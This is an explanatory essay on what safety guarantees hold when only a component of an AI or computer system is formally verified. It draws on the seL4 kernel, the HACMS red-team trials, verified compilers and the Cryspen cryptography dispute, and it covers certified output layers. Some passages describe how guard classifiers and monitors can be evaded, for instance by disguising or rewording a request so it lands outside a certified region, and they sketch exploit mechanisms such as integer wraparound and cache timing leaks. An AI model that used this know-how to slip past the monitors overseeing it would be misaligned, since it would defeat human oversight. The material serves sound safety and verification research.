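# What safety guarantees survive when only a small part of an AI system is certified

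## What is proved when only one part of a system is certified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that an engineered system, such as a program or circuit, behaves as its designers require. Unlike a test, which checks one input, a proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers have therefore proved properties of operating-system kernels and compilers. Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, so people who want guarantees about an AI system tend to prove something about only a small piece of it, such as a final layer, a filter on the model's answers, or the ordinary software through which the model acts.

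The *certified component* is the part of the system that has a proof, and the *uncertified remainder* is everything else. A guarantee *carries over* when the component's proven property, together with explicitly stated premises, implies the property wanted of the whole system. Guarantees often fail to carry over, mostly for logical reasons that arise before any engineering details are considered.

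### A classifier with a certified head

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the verification problem as deciding whether a given property holds of the network's output for every input in a chosen set. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. The exact statement proved is the *specification*, which may differ from what people want, and the record that the proof succeeded is the *certificate*.

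Suppose a company wants its chatbot to refuse requests for help with making poisons, so it trains a classifier to detect them. The large first part of the classifier, the *backbone*, is a language model that turns the text of a prompt into a long list of numbers, the *activations*. The small last part, the *head*, turns those numbers into a decision, "flag" or "pass". A *probe* is similar to a head, but researchers usually add it afterwards, to read some fact off the activations of a model built for another purpose. It is often a linear function. The backbone and head together make up a *guard*, a program that examines a finished input or output and passes or blocks it. A *monitor* instead checks states or actions while the system runs and can intervene before it finishes. Now suppose that a verifier has certified the head, but nobody has proved anything about the backbone.

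Verification researchers already work with this arrangement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. The proposers of safeNLP, one of the contest's test sets, used a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn sentences into points in a 30-dimensional space. They then trained heads of about 4,000 parameters each to sort the points into two classes, one head for questions about whether the speaker is a robot and one for medical queries. The verifiers in the contest worked only on the heads.

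### Two premises

Write f for the backbone, g for the head and h for a point in the space of activations. Let X be the set of prompts that ask for help with poisons, and B the region of activation space that the certificate covers. The argument from the head to the whole classifier then runs:

- Head premise: for every h in B, g(h) is "flag".
- Backbone premise: for every x in X, f(x) lies in B.
- Conclusion: for every x in X, g(f(x)) is "flag".

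The same argument works for any component if "flag" is replaced with "a safe decision". The argument is valid, but the certificate establishes only the premise about the head. If any poison request lands outside B, the certificate doesn't cover what the head does with it. The head may still flag the request, but nobody has proved that it will.

The backbone premise also relates two different kinds of thing. B is a geometric object, typically a box with an upper and a lower limit on each coordinate, while X is a set of meanings, namely requests for poison in any wording, language or cipher. Nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. This mismatch is called the *embedding gap*. safeNLP addresses it by generating examples. It alters characters and words in each sentence, uses a language model to rephrase the whole sentence, and takes the smallest box around the resulting points. Every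 generated variant lies in the box by construction, but that doesn't guarantee that other variants do.

A head that fails verification may still be part of a guard that works. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 safeNLP cases, proving 418 and finding a counterexample in each of the other 662. But each counterexample is a point in a box, and there may be no sentence in any language that the backbone would map to that point.

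A larger B makes the backbone premise easier to satisfy and the head premise harder. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this tradeoff with a toy example, a small network cut into two halves, where the first passes two numbers to the second. A crude calculation correctly bounds those numbers within ±5 and ±10, but these bounds are too wide for the second half to pass its check. Running sample inputs suggests ±2 and ±4, but samples can easily miss the extremes. The method therefore tries intermediate bounds of ±3 and ±5. When the verifier cannot confirm them, the method uses the bounds the verifier computed, ±4 and ±7, which are proven to hold for the first half's outputs and are narrow enough for the second half to pass. The safeNLP boxes correspond to the ±2 and ±4 bounds because they enclose samples.

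### Assume-guarantee contracts

Computer scientists formalize this kind of reasoning with an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states an assumption about a component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs when that assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule. To prove a property P of a system with parts M1 and M2, find an assumption A such that M1 ensures P whenever A holds, and then show that M2 satisfies A. In the chatbot, M1 is the head, M2 is the backbone, and A is the statement that the activation lies in B. With more parts, the contracts form a chain in which each guarantee serves as the next assumption. Duong and colleagues prove that if every link holds, the property holds for the whole network. If one link is missing, the property is proved only on the condition that the missing link holds.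 Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the same point about cars and drones with learned parts: a local guarantee supports a claim about the system only once someone has shown that its assumptions hold.

The rule can also be applied in reverse, starting from the safety requirement on the whole system. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute the weakest assumption about the neural network that would still guarantee that requirement, without examining the network. Any network that satisfies the assumption can be used in the system, and engineers can turn the assumption into a check that runs during operation.

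### Meeting the backbone premise

The most direct way to show that the backbone f sends every input in X into B is to prove it. This requires an X that a program can describe, such as one photograph with small changes to its pixels, or one sentence with any of its words swapped for entries on a synonym list. Listing all texts up to some length is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Proving that f sends all of X into B also means verifying the backbone, which certifying only the head was meant to avoid.

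A run-time check avoids this. For each prompt, the system computes f(x) and tests whether it lies in B, which takes 60 comparisons for a 30-dimensional box. If the point falls outside, the system ignores the head and takes a safe fallback action, so the backbone needs no proof. Zheng and colleagues base their scheme for vehicles on an old design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in which a capable learned controller drives until a monitor detects a violation and a simpler, verified controller takes over. The guarantee now depends on the check, the switch and the fallback, and on the fallback having enough time to work.

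Run-time checks are less useful for the poison classifier, because a program can test whether an activation lies in B but not whether a prompt belongs to X. The head flags everything inside B, so if the system also blocks everything outside B, it blocks every prompt. The company could certify a second region, where the head passes prompts, and send whatever falls outside both regions to a human reviewer. A poison request disguised well enough to land in the "pass" region would then go through, even though the head had fully met its specification. Run-time checks work better when the requirement concerns something a program can observe, such as a vehicle's speed or the name of the file an agent is about to delete. Even then they have limits because, as Zheng and colleagues note, some properties depend on hidden physical states or on future behaviour.

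Designers of some components made B the whole space of activations, so the backbone premise is always true. Examples are a last layer that caps every recommended dose at a fixed maximum and a program that forwards only the commands on a short list. A classifier head cannot usefully have this property, since a head that flags every point in the space flags every prompt. Designers can guarantee only the range or form of an output whatever the backbone does, which is usually less than they wanted.

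Where none of this is possible, one can still estimate how often requests miss the region B. Suppose that n poison requests, drawn independently from the same source as future ones, all land in B. If the true share of misses were p, the chance of seeing none in n draws would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 10,000 draws with no misses support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.03% of such requests miss the region. NNV, a tool in the 2026 competition, uses a more refined statistical method called conformal prediction, which can handle larger networks, though Ladner and colleagues point out that it yields only probabilistic guarantees. The 0.03% bound applies only to requests from the same source, so it does not cover a person who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

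### From the right decision to a safe outcome

Even if both premises hold, so that every prompt in X gets a "flag", people may still come to harm. The surrounding software may log the flag and answer anyway. A user may split the request into innocent questions, none of which is in X, or ask about a substance that the company forgot to include.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes this further step for machines. It writes the requirement as Φ(W(S(N))), where Φ is a property of a world W containing a system S, which in turn contains a network N. One derives a specification ψ for the network from Φ. A neural network verifier then proves that the network satisfies ψ, and a separate proof in a general-purpose theorem prover shows that ψ is enough to guarantee Φ. The second proof needs a mathematical model of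 the world, such as the equations of motion for a vehicle, and nobody has such equations for the users of a chatbot.

Even in the best-studied case, a proof about a network's decisions does not guarantee the outcome. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 of its test cases, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each property constrains the networks' output for a given range of their five inputs. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on what the pilots do with the advice, and on how the aircraft's new positions affect the network's next outputs. A system whose outputs change the world, and so its own later inputs, is called a *closed loop*. Researchers can verify closed loops when they have a model of the machine, as in the emergency braking system that Zheng and colleagues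 cite, but the guarantee is only as good as the model.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The main reason to certify only a head is that verifiers can't handle whole language models. Part of the difficulty is theoretical. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that verification is NP-complete for networks built from the simplest common unit, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A *complete* verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. An *incomplete* verifier computes bounds on the output quickly but sometimes has to return "unknown".

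A small example shows how the computed bounds can become too wide. Let x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1, and let a layer compute the sum y1 = x1 + x2 and the difference y2 = x1 − x2. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds y1 and y2, the result is exactly 2·x1, so it also lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks each number separately ignores how y1 and y2 are related and gives a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width. Such errors compound over many layers. Better methods track these relationships but need more memory. In tests by Duong and colleagues, the leading verifiers ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card when given image networks of more than nine blocks, each with three convolutional layers.

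The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties. Each property covered altered versions of a single picture, with alterations ranging from one changed pixel to small changes in every pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify because their attention layers multiply computed quantities with one another. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) identifies this multiplication as a main source of difficulty. The competition's dedicated transformer test used two image classifiers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which the proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. A tool named ACT proved all 200 properties, and α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's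 score calls for some caution because the proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" might have gone unnoticed. A test of image generators included larger networks with transformer parts, up to 68 million parameters, but varied only five input numbers.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which makes it some 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16 and 13 million times the size of the transformers in the dedicated test. Work on certifying language models themselves starts with much smaller ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which seeks certificates for the inner workings of transformers in a small neighbourhood of an input, targets BERT-tiny and GPT-2, both from 2019. By cutting networks into pieces, Duong and colleagues verified nearly seven times as many problems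 as the best existing tools, on 140 properties of seven networks. But their method still has to verify every piece, including the backbone.

For current language models, researchers have mostly turned to other kinds of guarantees. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists proofs about a wrapper around the model, statistical bounds over a distribution of prompts, test suites that search for failures without certifying anything, and monitors that enforce explicit rules on a model's actions. None of these covers the network's own worst-case behavior.

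## How have computer systems built around a small verified core fared?

Operating-system designers had already faced the problem of the uncertified remainder by 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force studied computers that many people used at once, not all of them cleared for the secrets stored there. An operating system then had 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code could read any part of memory, so a single mistake could give a hostile user control of the whole machine. The panel thought it virtually impossible to check so much code. It recommended concentrating security in one small part, the *reference monitor*, which would check every request for data or a device against a record of what the user was allowed to do.

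The panel set three conditions for the monitor. Every request must pass through it (*complete mediation*), it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, which the panel equated with being small enough to prove correct.

Without complete mediation, even a perfect monitor can't protect a system, because requests can bypass it. In 1972, memory protection restricted users' programs but usually not the operating system itself. A user who could not read a file could ask a system service to fetch it, and the service often had no way to identify the user. Without tamper-proofing, an intruder could add themselves to the file of authorised users, and the monitor, working as designed, would let them in. A monitor too large to analyse may check every request and remain unaltered, yet still contain a mistake that one odd input triggers. Testers can't rule that out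 by failing to break in, since they may have missed a route.

The monitor's small size makes it feasible to prove something about it. Complete mediation and tamper-proofing also depend on the rest of the machine, so they have the same role here as the backbone premise had for the poison classifier. A proof about the monitor's code can't establish them without premises about the hardware and anything else that can access memory.

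Security engineers later used the term *trusted computing base*, or TCB, for everything whose failure could break a guarantee. "Trusted" here means relied upon, with or without good reason. The TCB of a reference monitor includes the processor that runs it and the program that loads it. For verified software, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also counts the specification and the verification tools, because a mistake in either can make a proof worthless.

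### The seL4 kernel

The most thoroughly verified system of this kind is seL4, a *microkernel*, the part of an operating system that has to run with full control of the hardware. It divides memory among programs, passes messages between them and manages their permissions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, the proof took eleven, and the team spent another nine on its tools.

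The central theorem is *functional correctness*, which means that the C code can do only what a formal specification of the kernel permits. This rules out whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team extended this result. After the first seL4 proof was finished in 2009, users still had to trust the compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions. A later proof showed that the resulting binary matches the C code, and others showed that the specification implies integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (secrets don't leak from one program to another). The paper also reports that the team kept its proof current through almost a decade of changes, which matters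 because a proof applies only to the version of the code it covers.

All of this rests on premises listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs leave out about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts and that the unproved assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly. They also assume that no device misuses *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets devices such as disk controllers and network cards copy data into memory without going through the processor. A device that misuses DMA bypasses the kernel's memory protection and can overwrite the kernel, so complete mediation and tamper-proofing both fail. seL4's developers therefore require system builders to verify the drivers of such devices for the proof to apply to their system.

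The seL4 developers regard the proof's list of assumptions as an advantage, because anyone who wants to rely on the kernel has to examine a few specific statements instead of thousands of lines of code. That seems right, but some of the examining falls to people who didn't work on the proof. For example, whoever builds a drone around seL4 chooses its camera and radio, and a bad choice can void the guarantee even if the kernel is unchanged.

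### An aircraft with a hostile partition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such guarantees in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. A *red team* of professional attackers received the source code and design documents and tried to break in remotely. The tests excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues report that, at the start, the red team could make the quadcopter ignore its operator in mid-flight and then fly it themselves.

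In the first phase, the engineers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was memory safe, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually take effect. The last property does not cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving. The red team then spent six weeks trying to break into the aircraft and failed.

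The second phase is closer to a partly certified AI system. Real vehicles contain software that nobody is going to rewrite, so the engineers added an unverified Linux system running a camera application. The seL4 kernel confined Linux to one partition of the mission computer, and the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground, ran in the other. The engineers then gave the red team administrator access to Linux, so the attackers could run any code they liked inside it. In six weeks they failed to escape the partition or disrupt the operation of either aircraft. During one flight they attacked the quadcopter from on board and destroyed the camera application, but all the flight-critical functions kept working.

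The guarantee carried over because the flight software did not need the camera application to be correct, or even to be running. If the autopilot had steered by the camera's reports, the attackers could have sent it false reports through a channel that the kernel was configured to permit, and seL4 would have delivered them as its specification requires. Isolation protects the rest of a system from interference by the confined part, but not from bad information that the rest of the system relies on.

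*HACMS*, DARPA's case study for the public, reports that the partition attack on the Little Bird failed again when it was repeated in flight with two test pilots on board, and that nobody has hacked the system to this day. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report from Draper Laboratory, is more reserved. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the program. Some were in communications, much of which the program had put out of scope early on. Others arose because people misused the verification tools and believed they had guarantees they did not have.

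In the remaining cases, the specification itself was too weak. By the last phase the aircraft had a *geofence*, a monitor meant to keep them inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues say that engineers had proved the helicopter's version functionally correct, but Draper Laboratory lists a geofence violation on one of the air vehicles. Draper also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the specification relied on a poor model of how fast the vehicle could slow down. A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second with an assumed braking rate of 5 metres per second squared would need 10 metres. If the true rate on a wet road is 2.5, it needs 20 metres, so a controller proved to brake 10 metres before every obstacle will hit the obstacle.

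DARPA and Draper can both be right, because DARPA counted takeovers and escapes from the partition, while Draper counted every way the vehicles fell short of what their users wanted. The isolation proof addressed only the kinds of failure DARPA counted.

### Errors at the edge of the proof

HACMS tested a few vehicles against one group of attackers. Other researchers have searched verified software for mistakes more systematically, and their results show where the mistakes occur.

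CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the C program it started from. John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested.

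CompCert's wrong-code bugs were of two kinds. Six were in the front end, which reads the C program and was unverified at the time. One of these made the compiler treat −1 as a huge positive number in a comparison, so a function returned 0 when it should have returned 1. The other kind came from the model of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. One instruction has a 16-bit offset, which must be between −32,768 and 32,767, but the model lacked this limit. The proof therefore did not rule out invalid offsets, and CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such code.

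The testers found no bugs in the optimizing middle of CompCert after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's developers later verified the front end too. Someone familiar with the compiler's construction commented on Regehr's post *Trust, But Verify* that Csmith kept finding cases where newer versions stopped with an internal error. Those cases are consistent with the theorem, which covers the code CompCert produces but does not guarantee that it will always produce code.

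Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications. The other three were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause incorrect programs to pass verification.

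One of the shim bugs could make a system return wrong results even though its proof was correct. The verified part of Chapar assumes a reliable network, but its shim sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose one user stores the value "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network then delivers the "NA" packet again, the server applies it a second time and overwrites "Request". A third user can then see "Reply" but find "NA" in place of the request that prompted it, which the proof was supposed to rule out. In assume-guarantee terms, the verified component met its guarantee, but the shim did not satisfy the assumption on which that guarantee depended.

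Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the machines reach agreement, and found none. They did find many protocol-level bugs among the known bugs in mature unverified systems. Their sample of three research prototypes was small, and they concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere in the TCB. The bugs they found in the prototypes clustered in interface code only a few hundred lines long. Their testing toolkit, which targets this interface and not the verified code, detects 13 of the 16.

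By 2026, AI systems were both proving software correct and attacking it. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, together with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This is a strong result, but by itself it covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, and an attacker would send some other file.

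*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attacked lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that they wouldn't discourage Claude. It ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed in huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory error in the verified code.

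It did find a serious one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2^64. If a 156-byte ZIP file gives the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and the program may write far past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the same calculation. The fuzzers also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, about which nothing had been proved. It used the file's stated size without checking it and ran out of memory.

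The memory safety of the proved code extends to the whole program only if the runtime beneath it is safe, and the runtime here was ordinary C++. Fuzzers detect crashes and illegal memory accesses but could have missed a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong bytes, so ruling out that error depends on the theorems.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

In all these cases the proofs were at least complete for the code they were supposed to cover. A 2026 dispute over encryption software raised doubts about that too. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries from the company Cryspen, which promoted one of them, libcrux, as formally verified. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) quotes the phrase "the highest level of assurance" from the advertising. Nine of the flaws were in unverified code. One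 prevented some users of the messaging app Signal from decrypting messages, because two versions of a routine put bytes in a different order. Another let a counter pass its maximum and restart at zero, so the software reused a number that encryption requires to be unique.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains three of them in detail ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen). The simplest concerns the decompression step of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Decompression multiplies a number y by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. Half the divisor here is 2^(d−1), but the specification adds 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs to the reverse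 step, compression. For y = 0 and d = 1, the specification gives 1664/2 = 832, but the right answer is 0.

The program that users ran had the correct formula, so no valid proof could have shown that it matched the specification, and a real attempt at one would have exposed the specification's mistake. No attempt took place because the build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant module without checking it. The checker also accepted a false lemma about another routine without checking it. The lemma stated that each of the routine's outputs fits in a single bit, but the outputs are 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4095. Somebody had apparently copied the bound unchanged from a similar routine. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the file containing this lemma as fully verified.

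Kobeissi is not a neutral party. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and says Cryspen blocked it and closed its proposed fixes after the earlier disclosures. Readers can still check the arithmetic without relying on Kobeissi's word, since half of 1664 is 832, not zero.

Cryspen's chief research scientist replied to the first disclosures in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), before the specification errors were public. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code, and that users must also trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. The essay's best evidence is the record of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800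 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines, which matches what the Utah and distributed-systems studies found. Bhargavan also wrote that every proposed change must pass verification again before the developers accept it. Symbolic Software is more convincing on this point, because it searched the repository and found no automated job that ever switched on checking for the slow modules. Bhargavan later admitted to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories" (the public notices about the flaws), as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

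Kobeissi counts four errors "within" the verification boundary. In the three that Symbolic Software explains, no machine had checked the proof in question, so they are evidence against the label "verified" rather than against machine-checked proof. The fourth concerns ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, where developers had assumed a false statement about multiplication as an axiom, which made the proofs that used it unsound. Users can't tell the difference unless the vendor states which proofs have been checked by machine and which have been taken for granted.

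Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that the firm's tally had reached sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects by April 2026. Kobeissi then turned to Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code from the programming language Rust into F*, the language the proofs are written in. A proof about the translation applies to the original code only if the translation preserves the code's meaning. For *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five programs with deliberate security flaws. All five pass their functional tests and go through Hax without a warning. In some, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust version. In others, a programmer can insert unproven facts, or the translation is faithful but can't express the property that matters. Because these are demonstrations rather than shipped bugs, they show that a careless or dishonest developer could get flawed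 code past Hax, but they are little evidence of how often that has happened.

### Leaks through timing

seL4's developers know that one premise of its confidentiality proof is false. The proof assumes that their hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the model, which describes the contents of memory and the processor's registers, omits how long an operation takes.

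A program can learn another program's secret by timing its own memory accesses, even if the two share no memory. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. The spying program fills the cache with its own data and waits for the other program to run. That program reads one of two addresses, depending on whether a bit of its secret key is 0 or 1, and each address displaces a different piece of the spy's data. The spy then reads its data again and times each access. The displaced piece takes longer to read because it has to come from main memory, so the spy can tell which address was read and infer the bit. Neither program touches the other's memory, so a kernel can mediate every memory access perfectly and still not prevent the leak.

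In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that made this problem much more serious. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before they know whether the program will need them or has permission to run them. If the program doesn't need them or lacks permission, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can make the processor fetch a secret this way, in Meltdown's case from the kernel's memory, and then recover the secret by timing memory accesses.

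None of this refuted a theorem about seL4. seL4's developers limit the confidentiality result to the channels in their model, which in practice covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. The functional correctness and integrity proofs don't use the false premise, so they still hold. But a customer who took "proved confidentiality" to mean that no program can learn another's secrets was relying on a guarantee the proof never included. Cryptographic code has the same weakness. Programmers try to make every operation take the same time whatever the key is, but an optimizing compiler may undo this. Bhargavan says Cryspen offers no formal guarantee against timing leaks in the compiled program.

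Isolation held in the HACMS trials, and memory safety held in the proved parts of lean-zip. A failed attack alone is weak evidence, as the Air Force panel knew, but it counts for more here because the same people, using the same tools in the same weeks, found mistakes in adjacent unproved code or wrecked it. There is no comparable evidence for promises about communications, timing or the fit between a specification and its users' wishes, because the proofs did not cover them. Nor did anyone promise that the confined software would do its own job well. The kernel on the Little Bird would have protected the flight controls even if the camera application had misread every image.

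## What can a certified final layer promise?

A cap on recommended doses works on any number the network passes to it, so its guarantee requires no assumptions about the backbone. Other final layers built on the same principle guarantee much more. Some force a classifier to rank its options in a permitted order, some keep several numbers within joint limits, and some make a language model write text in a valid format. The proofs cover every output the system can produce, but they treat each output separately, which leaves much unproven in tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance.

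### A layer that reorders scores

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks are a standard test for verifiers, began as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The networks approximate it in less than 3 megabytes, which suits the small memories of aircraft computers. Once a second, one of them receives the distance and direction of another aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017) presented an early verifier for neural networks and set out ten rules for these scores. The verifier proved most of the rules but found violations of two, one of them in 35 networks.

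Engineers can enforce such rules on every output instead of checking them in advance. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) does this with a *self-correcting layer*. Each rule in the paper has a condition on the input, which a program must be able to decide, and a required order of the scores. The order consists of comparisons such as "weak left scores higher than clear of conflict", joined by "and" and "or". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules fit this form. The other limits the size of a single score.

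The layer comes after the network's last layer and receives both the input and the scores. It then works as follows:

1. It finds the rules whose conditions hold for this input. If the scores already satisfy them, it returns the scores unchanged.
2. Otherwise it combines the required orders and splits the result into alternatives, each a plain list of "this option above that one". Alternatives that let the network's top choice stay on top come first.
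3. For each alternative, it draws an arrow from the higher option to the lower one in every pair. If the arrows form a loop, no ranking can satisfy them all, and it moves on to the next alternative.
4. At the first alternative without a loop, it ranks the options in an order that respects the arrows. It then hands out the network's own scores again, the highest to the first option and so on down.
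5. If every alternative contains a loop, it abstains.

Rule 2 requires that if the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Leino and colleagues, who use a version in which the highest score wins, work through a case that breaks this rule. The layer can repair the scores by putting "clear of conflict" above any one of the turns. In this case it puts "clear of conflict" above weak right. One ranking that satisfies this is, from highest to lowest, weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left.

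| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
| After | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |

The five numbers are the same as before, the rule now holds, and the pilot still gets the advice "weak left".

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer's output satisfies the rules whenever some order of the scores can, and that the layer abstains only when none can. This holds for every input and every setting of the network's weights, provided that no two scores are exactly equal, which a tie-breaking step can ensure. They also prove that the layer keeps the network's top choice whenever some permitted order has that choice on top. The layer therefore does not reduce accuracy as long as the rules never exclude the right answer, because it leaves every correct top choice in place. If the rules do exclude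 the right answer, the layer will not put that answer on top, even when the network did.

Of the 45 original networks, 36 violated at least one rule that applied to them. With the layer attached, all 45 satisfy the nine rules. They also gave the same top advice as the originals on all 5,000 test inputs per network. This shows that corrections seldom change the advice, but not that the advice was good, because the test counted the original networks' answers as correct. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with about 24 million parameters. The delay grows with the number of options to rank, not with the size of the backbone, which is a great advantage over the verifiers in the first section.

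The rules are often weak. Under Rule 3, "clear of conflict" must not score highest when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The rule doesn't specify which way to turn, so a turn in the wrong direction satisfies it.

Even a rule that holds for every output of the network can fail for the advice the pilot receives. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu scores the advisories for several possible positions of the intruder and averages the scores, weighted by probability. Suppose two positions are equally likely and rule 3 applies to both. "Clear of conflict" scores 6 for each position. Weak left scores 10 for the first position, weak right scores 10 for the second, and all other scores are 0. Both sets of scores obey the rule, but the averages are 6 for "clear of conflict" and 5 for each weak turn, so the system breaks the rule by advising no turn. Engineers could move the layer after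 the averaging, but the program would then have to determine from uncertain position data whether the intruder is straight ahead.

### Limits on numbers

Many controllers output numbers, such as the power for each of several motors, instead of choosing from a list. For these, a *projection layer* replaces the network's output with the nearest permitted one. In *Pinet* (2025), the layer returns the point z in C(x) that minimizes ‖z − y_raw‖², where C(x) is the permitted set for an input x and y_raw is the network's raw output. If two motors may draw at most 10 units of power between them and the network outputs 8 and 6, the layer subtracts 2 units from each and returns 6 and 4.

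The older approach penalizes violations during training. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that this makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out once the network is in use. A projection layer rules them out whatever the network has learned.

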